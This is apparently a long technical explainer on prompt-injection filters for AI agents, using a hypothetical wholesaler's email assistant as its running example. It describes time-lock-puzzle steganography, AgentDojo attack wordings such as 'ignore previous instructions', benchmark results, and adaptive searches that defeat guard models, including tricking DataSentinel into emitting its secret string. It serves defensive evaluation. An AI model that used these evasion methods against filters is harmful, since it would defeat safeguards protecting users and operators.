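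The theorem states that for any such *G*, there are a language model *M*′ and an adversarial prompt generator *G*′ such that prompts from *G*′ can make *M*′ produce harmful output, and no filter significantly faster than *M*′ can distinguish them from *G*'s prompts. The formal version starts with an ordinary model *M* and builds *M*′ to behave exactly like *M* on almost all of *G*'s prompts. Ordinary testing would therefore be very unlikely to reveal the difference.

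The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes about *t* steps, one after another, so a solver with more computers would not finish sooner. To make one, choose two large prime numbers *p* and *q*, multiply them to get *n*, and choose a number *r*. The solution is

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who has only *n* and *r* must square *r*, take the remainder, square the result, and so on *t* times. The maker knows *p* and *q*, so can replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

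If *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, then *n* = 33. The solver squares repeatedly mod 33 and gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The maker divides 2⁵ = 32 by 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 12, and calculates 2¹² mod 33, which is also 4. The shortcut hardly matters with numbers this small, but with realistic primes and *t* at a billion, the solver has to do a billion squarings and the maker a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades.

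To attack *M*′, the adversary makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Further processing turns the puzzle and the encrypted instruction into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. The adversary hides this string in an ordinary email. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. If *G* gives "Regards" and "Thanks" equal probability, a 0 can select one and a 1 the other. The adversary uses the string's bits in place of the random numbers, so the result looks like any other email from *G*.

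*M*′ reverses the process. It includes a copy of *G*, so it can recover the bits from the words they selected. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. The filter can recover the same bits, because *G* is public, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Any filter that could tell the adversary's emails from harmless ones would break the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

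Recovering the string is difficult because words rarely have equal probabilities. If a word has a probability of ¾, three of the four possible pairs of bits would select it, so the word alone does not reveal which pair the adversary used. The construction uses this leftover information to select later words, which lets *M*′ recover the whole string.

Ball and colleagues also prove results for other filters. One result covers filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on, as long as they make only certain kinds of edit. Another covers filters on the model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model, but only where nobody can readily tell whether an output is harmful. Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. At the wholesaler, a payment to an account that is not on the supplier list is easy to recognise, so this theorem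 does not apply to that check.

### What an existence proof leaves open

The theorem establishes that a model like *M*′ exists, and its proof constructs one specifically to unpack puzzles from the choice of words in its prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior". The theorem doesn't show that the wholesaler's assistant has this kind of weakness, or how often the wholesaler's filter would miss attacks that work on the assistant.

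Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter models it cannot inspect. Its filter would need to work on every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule out a general guarantee. They also point out that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones, and cite the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that external filtering can make any model safe, but a business choosing a filter for one known model doesn't need such a general guarantee.

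The theorem covers only filters that do much less computation than *M*′. Formally, the filter takes fewer than about *t*^ε steps, where ε is some number below 1, and *M*′ takes at least on the order of *t*. If ε were ½ and *t* a trillion, the theorem would cover filters that take under a million steps. It does not imply that every guard with a tenth of the main model's parameters must fail. The 2026 version concludes that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability, but the theorem shows only that much weaker filters fail on some models, which does not settle how strong a filter has to be on others.

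Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further and applies the result to any filter-based system. Its practical example is a simple cipher that researchers used to get forbidden requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues attribute the cipher's success to the failure of safety mechanisms inside the models, so it is unclear how far the example applies to separate filters.

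Their own experiments are more direct, though they tested jailbreaks rather than injected emails. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, 34% passed Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, and 79% passed Google's ShieldGemma. When the researchers encoded the prompts with a simple letter-shifting cipher, the rates rose to 88% and 92%. This is good evidence that a guard can miss text it can't decode. It does not reproduce the theorem, because a filter could try the common ciphers with little computation, while the theorem's puzzles allow no such shortcut. In the unencoded tests, Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, was larger than two of the three main models, so its misses there can't simply be the result of having less computing power than the model it protects. A prompt that passes the filter still has to work on the main model. The paper gives two examples of encoded prompts that did, both on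 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The chance that both models fail

If the wholesaler relies only on a guard and the assistant's own resistance, an injected email does harm when the guard misses it and the assistant then follows it. The probability of such a breach is

P(breach) = P(main model falls) × P(guard misses, given that the main model would fall).

The last term is the conditional miss rate. It can differ from the guard's ordinary miss rate, which also counts attacks the assistant would have ignored anyway.

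Suppose the assistant would follow 20% of injected emails, and the guard misses 10% of them regardless of whether they would work on the assistant. Out of 1,000 injected emails, 200 would work and the guard would miss 20 of those, so the probability of a breach is 2%. Now suppose the guard is more likely to miss the emails that work on the assistant, and misses 60% of the 200. It would then let 120 working attacks through, and the probability of a breach would be 12%.

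A guard that lets 120 of 1,000 injected emails through has a miss rate of 12% on those emails. If the rate were 10%, the guard would miss 100 emails, and the probability of a breach could not exceed 10% even if all 100 attacks worked. The vendor may still have honestly measured 10% on a test set with easier attacks. A buyer who multiplies the vendor's figure by the assistant's failure rate assumes that the attacks they face are similar to those in the vendor's test, and that the two models fail independently.

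In Biswas's data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without a filter followed 41% of 210 injections hidden in documents. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 60% of the injections that worked, giving a breach rate of 0.41 × 0.60, or about 25%. It missed 56% of all 210. Protect AI's classifier missed 64% of the working injections and 68% of all of them. Both classifiers' failures were therefore roughly independent of whether the attack worked, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest correlation.

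Biswas treats this independence as a fault, because the classifiers did not catch working attacks more often than failed ones. But the optimistic calculation assumes independence. These classifiers gave weak protection because they missed more than half of all the attacks. The test also differs from the wholesaler's case, because 150 of the injections asked for things like a translation or a reply in emoji, and the main model had no tools. The classifiers were much smaller than Qwen and trained for a different job, so we can't infer from their independence what happens when the guard and the main model are the same.

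### One model in both roles

Using the same model as guard and assistant may raise the conditional miss rate, because both copies have the same learned behaviour. If a certain style of writing makes the model treat a stranger's text as if its user had written it, that style may work in both roles. If the model doesn't recognise a common invoice fraud, it may miss the fraud as a guard and then pay the invoice as an assistant. An attacker also has only one model to study.

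Different models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among three wrong answers. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. Models agreed more when they had the same developer and when they were more accurate, and accuracy mattered more in this dataset. Two very accurate models from competing companies may therefore make many of the same errors.

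These figures can't be used directly in the breach formula, which requires the rate at which one model fails when the other does. Kim and colleagues instead measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Two judges that can only answer yes or no will always match when both are wrong. In another test, closer to what the formula requires, twenty models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from a human's. Those errors were strongly correlated even between models from different companies. But the human ratings were subjective, and none of the CVs was an attack.

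Buying a guard from another vendor may help less than expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models that judge other models' answers and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. Changing the type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge tended to make the same mistakes on grading tasks. Neither result concerns prompt injection, where Biswas found little correlation between small classifiers and a larger language model.

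There are also reasons to use the same model as both agent and detector. A strong model may miss far fewer attacks than a small classifier, and the change of task may be enough for it to notice an instruction that it would otherwise follow. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in both roles.

Suppose the assistant would follow 20% of injected emails and the wholesaler is choosing between two guards. A small classifier misses 30% of attacks, independently of whether they work on the assistant, so 6% of attacks succeed. A copy of the assistant misses only 5% of attacks overall, but it misses 20% of those that work on the assistant, so 4% succeed. On these figures the copy is the better guard as long as the attacks stay the same, even though its failures are strongly correlated with the assistant's. But an attacker who can test emails against the model would send more of those that fool it both as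 guard and as assistant.

The wholesaler can estimate the conditional miss rate for its own system. It would first run a varied set of injections through the assistant, with the guard off and the payment tool disconnected from the bank, and keep the ones the assistant follows. It would then run each candidate guard on only those injections, at the guard's usual threshold, and count how many the guard misses. The initial set has to be fairly large, because if the assistant follows 20% of 200 injections, only 40 remain for comparing the guards.

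## Tests of filters against fixed sets of attacks

The wholesaler would need several hundred injections and a safe copy of its systems to run that comparison. Researchers usually use a shared benchmark instead, which supplies a simulated workplace and a list of attacks that someone wrote before seeing the filter. Some filters score almost perfectly on one benchmark but fail on another.

### How AgentDojo pairs tasks with attacks

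*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that many later studies of filters use. It simulates four workplaces. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill that arrived as a file, and a set of injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

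| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Online banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has grown since then, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives more than 900 combinations.

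For each combination, AgentDojo places the injection somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and gives the agent the user's task. The agent decides which tools to call, and its calls change the simulated inbox or bank account. Ordinary code then checks from the result whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

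The attacker's goal also needs wording around it to persuade the agent. The most effective wording that Debenedetti and colleagues tried addresses the model by name, claims to come from the user, and says the model must do an important task first. It worked on GPT-4o in 47.7% of combinations. The rate fell to about 23% when the message gave the wrong name for either the user or the model, so a benchmark's results can depend heavily on a few words in the attack.

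### PromptArmor's results

PromptArmor, the filter that prompts a general-purpose language model to find and delete injected text, has some of the best published scores on AgentDojo. Shi and colleagues, who reported them in July 2025, ran all 629 combinations with GPT-4.1 as the agent and put each attacker's goal in four published wordings. These were a command to ignore previous instructions, an imitation of a system message, an announcement of an important message, and the same announcement with the user's name and the model's version added.

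| Filter | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |

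With GPT-4.1 as the guard, a few injections got past the filter, but none worked. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks than it did with no filter, because it could continue working from the cleaned text instead of following the attacker.

Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier, named after the small network it is built on, missed more than a fifth of the injections and flagged more than a quarter of the clean tool results. With this filter, the agent completed fewer than half as many user tasks as it did without one. Debenedetti and colleagues had already found that a Protect AI classifier raised too many false alarms on AgentDojo. DataSentinel, a language model fine-tuned as a detector, raised few false alarms but missed 49% of the injections.

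Shi and colleagues counted a goal as achieved if any of the four wordings worked, so a rate of 0% means that none of 2,516 attempts succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 2,516 different injected texts would provide, because the attempts reuse roughly 108 texts (27 goals in four wordings each) in many combinations.

GPT-4.1 might also have seen AgentDojo during training. To check, Shi and colleagues gave it the beginning of each sample and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released before AgentDojo existed, also cut attack success to 6.8%. Memorising the benchmark probably doesn't explain the results. But since 2022 people have been publishing injections that tell a model to ignore its instructions, so GPT-4.1 could easily have learned what such attacks look like without seeing AgentDojo's.

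### Why a vulnerable model can still detect attacks

GPT-4.1 missed about one injection in 800 as a guard, even though it carried out the attacker's goal in more than half of the combinations as an agent. Part of the reason is that a guard has only one question to answer. The wording of these attacks probably helped too. A message that calls the model by name and demands immediate action is more likely to distract an agent, but it is also easier for a guard to spot, because genuine bank statements and calendar entries hardly ever contain one. None of the four wordings is disguised as ordinary business text or designed to influence the guard.

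Some guard models also need a definition of prompt injection. GPT-3.5 couldn't explain the term when Shi and colleagues asked what it meant, and it missed 60.2% of the injections when used as a guard. When they added a definition written by GPT-4.1, the miss rate fell to 15.7%. The false alarm rate rose from 0.06% to 11.2%, so some of the improvement came from flagging more text of every kind. The newer models did equally well with different prompts.

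### Whether a small guard is enough

A guard must check every tool result, so operators prefer a small one. Shi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open family of models, as PromptArmor's guard. Each model can answer straight away or write out reasoning first.

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of clean tool results without reasoning. With reasoning, it instead missed 75.7% of the injections. The 8-billion-parameter model raised few false alarms and missed 26.6% of the injections without reasoning and 15.8% with it. The 32-billion-parameter model performed close to GPT-4.1 with or without reasoning.

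Shi and colleagues conclude that a 32-billion-parameter model is large enough to act as a guard. A company could run a model of that size on its own server, but the result doesn't support using a very small prompted model. The experiment covers only one model family, and the prompt may have suited the larger models better.

Other small models have a similar problem when developers rely on prompting alone. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested three of them on 5,000 emails from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant, and on 330 prompts from NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, caught 96% of the contest emails but flagged 42% of the harmless prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 60% and flagged 9%, while Phi-4-mini caught 17% and flagged 1%. The models differed mainly in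 how readily they flagged text, and none combined a high catch rate with few false alarms.

According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), fewer than 1% of the contest emails fully achieved the attacker's goal. A guard could therefore catch most of the emails and still miss many of those that worked.

Wu and Maslowski tried to reduce false alarms by having one copy of the model argue that a text was an attack, another argue that it was harmless, and a third decide. The Llama model's false alarm rate fell from 9% to 5%, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, from 60% to 15%.

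Small models do much better when trained for the task. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, one of the detectors Liu compared, has 71 million parameters, about an eighth as many as the smallest Qwen3. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 61% of injections on both AgentDojo and τ-bench. This is within the range of Liu's prompted judges, which have around a hundred times as many parameters. At its default threshold, it flagged none of the clean tool results.

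A prompted model has to understand a written description of an attack, apply it to an unfamiliar text and put its answer in the right format. It relies on abilities it learned for other purposes, and a very small model may not have enough of them. A classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples to make a single decision, and it only has to produce a score. Shi's size experiment is therefore weak evidence about small trained guards. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, claim that trained classifiers with about 400 million parameters balance accuracy and speed better than GPT-4o, although they work for a company in this business.

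### LlamaFirewall

Meta's LlamaFirewall (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines a small trained classifier with a large prompted judge. The classifier, Prompt Guard 2, reads the user's messages and the tool results. The judge, AlignmentCheck, prompts a large model with the user's request, the agent's steps so far and its latest action, to check whether that action serves the request.

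Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the filters on recordings of AgentDojo runs by ten models. Each model had done the tasks once without an attack and once with an attack that used the "important message" wording. If a filter flagged anything during a successful attack, they counted the attack as stopped. If it flagged anything during a clean run in which the agent had completed its task, they counted the task as lost.

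| Filter | Attack success rate | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without it. AlignmentCheck stopped 84% of these attacks, but the agents completed nearly a tenth fewer tasks.

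The table also allows a rough test of whether the two filters fail independently. Prompt Guard 2 let through 43% of the attacks that had worked without a filter, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their failures were independent, about 7% of those attacks would get past both, for an overall attack success rate of 1.2%. The actual rate was somewhat higher, at 1.75%, which suggests that the filters share some weaknesses even though one reads incoming text and the other checks actions.

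PromptArmor's 0% attack success rate and LlamaFirewall's 1.75% don't show which filter is better, because the tests were different. Shi and colleagues ran a live agent on a newer model, tried four attack wordings, and let the agent continue after PromptArmor deleted the injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recordings of earlier agent runs with one attack wording, and they warn that Prompt Guard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

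AlignmentCheck's performance also depended on the size of the model it ran on. On Meta's own test of hijacked agents, Llama 4 Maverick caught more than 83% of the hijackings and raised false alarms on 2.5% of the normal runs. Chennabasappa and colleagues also tried models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on AgentDojo. These smaller models still blocked attacks, but they stopped so much legitimate work that the agents completed far fewer tasks.

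### Scores that do not carry over

Meta narrowed what Prompt Guard detects in its second version. The first version was meant to flag any attempt to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. The second is meant to flag only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions. On Meta's private set of English jailbreaks, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5%, compared with 21.2% for the first version.

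Liu tested the same version of Prompt Guard 2 at the same false-alarm rate, and it caught a much smaller share of indirect injections. It caught 69% on AgentDojo, 58% on τ-bench and 10% on BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Many of BIPIA's injections are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task or to change how the model answers the user, so they contain few obvious signs of a jailbreak.

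Other detectors varied even more. PIGuard caught 95% of attacks on BIPIA, the best result there, but only 2% on AgentDojo. Its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, explains the difference. Liu excluded attacks in that data from the 95% figure, and including them raised it only to 98%. But the unseen attacks came from the same generator as those in the training data and appeared in the same kinds of text. Prismor, a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, caught 72% on AgentDojo and 15% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20% and 95%, respectively.

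Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the detectors in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation for catch rates was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, chance could explain either figure. False-alarm rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. A detector that flags too much clean data in one agent will probably do so in another, but a high catch rate in one agent is much weaker evidence of a high catch rate in another.

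A detector's threshold can also make it look better than it is. Protect AI's classifier missed 22% of the injections in Shi's test, which might seem tolerable if false alarms did little harm. When Liu raised the threshold of what appears to be the same classifier until it flagged only 1% of AgentDojo's clean results, it caught 0.5% of the injections.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Suppose the wholesaler's bank emails its customers a warning about hidden instructions in invoices. The warning may quote an example, and it will use many of the words that a classifier associates with attacks. If a benchmark's harmless half consists of recipes and travel questions, a filter can score well on it and still block the warning.

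Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured this effect with 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and the design of system prompts. They wrote 600 of these themselves and took the other 872 from public collections. Their main measure of ordinary performance was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that are attacks) with recall *R* (the share of attacks that the filter flags):

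*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Shire and Kim trained three types of detector and measured their F1 scores, where a perfect filter scores 1. One detector scored above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts from public collections. The researchers tried every threshold from 0 to 1, but no detector kept its F1 score at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of these prompts.

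Shire and Kim then added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. This almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written themselves, but the detectors still flagged far more than 10% of the prompts from public collections. A vendor that tests its filter only on its own difficult examples could easily conclude, wrongly, that it has fixed the false alarms. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so a business shouldn't expect its filter to flag a third of ordinary mail.

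*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that as Prompt Guard 2 learned through retraining to catch more attacks hidden in Wikipedia text, its false-alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate for text from every other source stayed at 3% or below. The classifier had presumably learned to treat something about Wikipedia's style as a sign of an attack.

Results look better on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, and several other guards flagged almost none. But a false-alarm rate means little without a catch rate at the same threshold, because a filter that never flags anything would have no false alarms. Google's ShieldGemma had no false alarms on NotInject, but it let most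 of the jailbreak prompts through in Ball's tests. Phi-4-mini did almost perfectly on NotInject but missed most of the contest emails.

A filter can flag harmless text even when it contains no suspicious words. Liu ran the tool calls that solve AgentDojo's user tasks, without attacks or a language model, and collected 339 clean results. Protect AI's classifier flagged 30% of them. Because most tasks need several tool calls, it flagged at least one result in 69% of the tasks. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails. If the wholesaler tested this classifier on old emails, it would see few false alarms, but the classifier might then block much of what the assistant's tools returned.

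### What a fixed test can establish

A good score on a fixed test is evidence that a filter stops known attacks, including published injections that an attacker copies unchanged. That protection has some value because copying takes little skill. A bad score is more conclusive, because a filter that misses a fifth of the attacks on a public list is unlikely to do better against someone who is trying to get past it. False-alarm rates are also easier to trust than catch rates, since suppliers sending ordinary invoices aren't trying to trigger the filter.

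Attackers can change what they send, so Liu describes the catch rates as upper bounds. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence against any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at each new filter. Shi and colleagues included one test with attacks aimed at PromptArmor, and few succeeded, but PromptArmor's headline figures come from the four published attack wordings.

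Those figures are weak evidence on their own, because a simple phrase list could match or beat PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 in this test. A programmer who had read the AgentDojo code could write a rule that deletes any passage containing one of the four wordings. The rule would stop all 2,516 attempts and hardly ever raise a false alarm, but rewording the attacks would defeat it immediately. PromptArmor would probably catch many of the reworded attacks, because a language model can recognise an instruction it hasn't seen before. The test doesn't measure how many, because it contains no reworded attacks.

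## Tests of filters against attackers who adapt

An attacker whose email fails can reword it and send another. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (released October 2025, accepted at USENIX Security 2026), Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences, revising each attack based on how earlier attempts had done. They report success rates above 90% against most of the twelve. Most of the papers that introduced those defences had claimed attack success rates close to zero.

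In earlier work, Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences against indirect injection, each more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

### How an attack adapts

All of Nasr's attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which token changes would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores. Search methods use an ordinary language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts. In the fourth family of attacks, people do all of this by hand.

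Nasr and colleagues attacked the four filters with automated search and with human attackers. They chose 80 pairings of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo. For each pairing, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of the injected text, eight at a time, for up to 800 tries. Its input included earlier attempts, the agent's responses to them, a rating from 1 to 10 by another model, and the filter's verdict and confidence score. The confidence score showed when blocked texts were getting closer to passing.

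These assumptions favour the attacker. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. Someone emailing the wholesaler would never see the filter's score. However, three of the four filters are models that anyone can download, so the attacker could practise on a private copy and send the email only once it worked there. The copy would lack the wholesaler's system prompt and might run a different main model, so some of those emails would fail on the real system, though the experiment doesn't show how many.

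### Four filters against the search

In the table below, a success means at least one of up to 800 tries achieved the attacker's goal. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's "important message" wording. The median number of tries covers only the pairings in which the search succeeded.

| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
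| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, but the search succeeded against the unfiltered model in three quarters of the pairings. A buyer who ran only the fixed test would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no protection.

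The first row matters for judging the filters, because the headline figure of 90% includes attacks that the main model would have followed anyway. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filters cut the search's success from 100% to between 71% and 94%, and the attacker needed roughly two to four times as many tries. On GPT-5 Mini, Prompt Guard made no difference to the success rate, while Model Armor cut it by a quarter and PIGuard by about a third. Protect AI's figure is slightly higher than the figure for no filter, probably because Nasr and colleagues had to leave out some of the attacker's goals when they tested it. (The filter had mistaken the secrets to be stolen for attacks and removed them.)

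PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of users' tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much ordinary work will block some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether PIGuard would still resist attacks if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Many of the texts that got through presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in the user's own task, such as record-keeping that company policy required. A filter that flagged these texts would also flag many genuine administrative notes. Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks got past several filters used together, but they give no figures for this.

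### Five hundred people

More than 500 people took part in Nasr's contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, participants tried to write a text that would hijack an agent in AgentDojo. The organisers hid the names of the models and did not say whether a defence was running, but participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge.

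The search had also attempted 29 of the same scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each, but this compares a single run of the search with up to several hundred people. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as one skilled person, and people collectively succeeded in every scenario because so many of them tried.

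The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of how well a filter worked. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard in place. The rate probably rose because the contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had found one kept submitting trimmed versions of it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. A low success rate can also make defenses look stronger than they are. Hardly any of the emails in the LLMail-Inject contest fully worked, but an attacker needs only one that does to steal data.

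### An alarm that is meant to be fooled

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that detects injected instructions by using a model's tendency to follow them. The filter gives a separate model a random string and asks it to repeat the string while ignoring the text that follows, such as the supplier's email. If the email is harmless, the model repeats the string. If the email contains an instruction, the model is likely to follow that instead, and the filter raises an alarm when the string is missing.

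An ordinary model is too hard to distract to do this reliably, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one to be more easily distracted. They alternated between improving a set of injections to evade the alarm model while still misleading the main model, and retraining the alarm model to catch them. They report almost no false alarms and a miss rate of at most 7% against nine existing attacks. They also tested three adaptive attacks, assuming the attacker knew everything except the random string, and found the filter still highly effective in most cases.

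They acknowledged a weakness when the attacker wants the same kind of task as the user but with a different result, because the email then needs no new instruction and nothing distracts the alarm model. It would be close to this case if the wholesaler's employee asked the assistant to make a payment from an email with fraudulently changed bank details.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic flaw. The alarm model has the secret string in the same context as the email, so an injection can get the model to produce the string without the attacker knowing it. The correct string passes the filter's check, and the email goes to the main model, which follows the attacker's real instruction.

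Choudhary and colleagues write the miss rate as

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is the probability that the alarm model ignores the injection and repeats the string as asked, and ε₂ is the probability that it obeys the injection and produces the string for that reason. Against ordinary attacks ε₂ is practically zero, because no ordinary attacker asks for the string. Making the model easier to distract lowers ε₁, which is why DataSentinel does well on existing attacks. It also makes the model more obedient to whoever wrote the email, which raises ε₂ once an attacker knows about the check.

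Their attack was written by hand, with no search or training. DataSentinel caught less than 13% of the injections for six of the seven kinds of task they tried, and between 1% and 2% for the worst. It caught 54% for the seventh, summarising, which its developers had used in training. The main models then carried out the attacker's task up to 88% of the time. Compared with the same model before fine-tuning, DataSentinel was about one percentage point better on existing attacks and up to 88 points worse on this one.

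Nasr and colleagues also broke DataSentinel, using reinforcement learning. Their attacking model was given the paper's description of the method and rewarded partly for making the alarm model likely to produce the string. At first almost every attempt failed. Midway through training, the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. By the end, the main model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence. These tests involved jobs such as sorting spam, not agents with tools, but the flaw is in the check itself and would presumably carry over to agents.

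MELON, the other defence that depends on a hidden test, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's and flags an attack if the agent makes the same tool calls. On one model, the search beat MELON in 76% of pairings without information about its design and in 95% with that information, so keeping the design secret would have helped a little.

DataSentinel's history is a reason to be cautious about *PIShield* (2025), which detects injections from a model's hidden states. Its developers attacked it with full access to both the detector's model and the main model. They found that it rarely missed, because optimising a text to mislead the main model also made the text easier to detect. That may well be true of the attack they used, but Liu and colleagues also tested their own defence, DataSentinel, against attackers who knew its design, and they didn't think of the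 attack that broke it.

### Whether PromptArmor faced a strong attacker

Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor against attacks aimed at it, and the attacker achieved only 0.34% of its goals. They used AgentVigil, a program that rewrites attack templates and keeps the versions that work most often. They ran it once on unprotected agents and once on agents with PromptArmor, and took the five best templates from each run.

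| Templates tuned on | Success with no filter | PromptArmor's miss rate | Success with PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agents | 70.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Agents with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 2.3% | 0.34% |

PromptArmor missed fewer of the templates tuned against it, whereas successful adaptation should have made it miss more. Those templates were also only about half as effective against an agent with no filter. The tuning therefore seems to have achieved very little, and the 0.34% is better evidence about AgentVigil than about PromptArmor.

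AgentVigil probably had too few successes to learn from, because it improves templates according to how often they succeed, and almost nothing succeeded against PromptArmor. Nasr's search received a graded score even for failed attempts. It also wrote a separate text for each pairing, whereas AgentVigil's templates had to work across many tasks. Nasr and colleagues cite PromptArmor's evaluation as an example of researchers applying a general-purpose attack without redesigning it for the defence.

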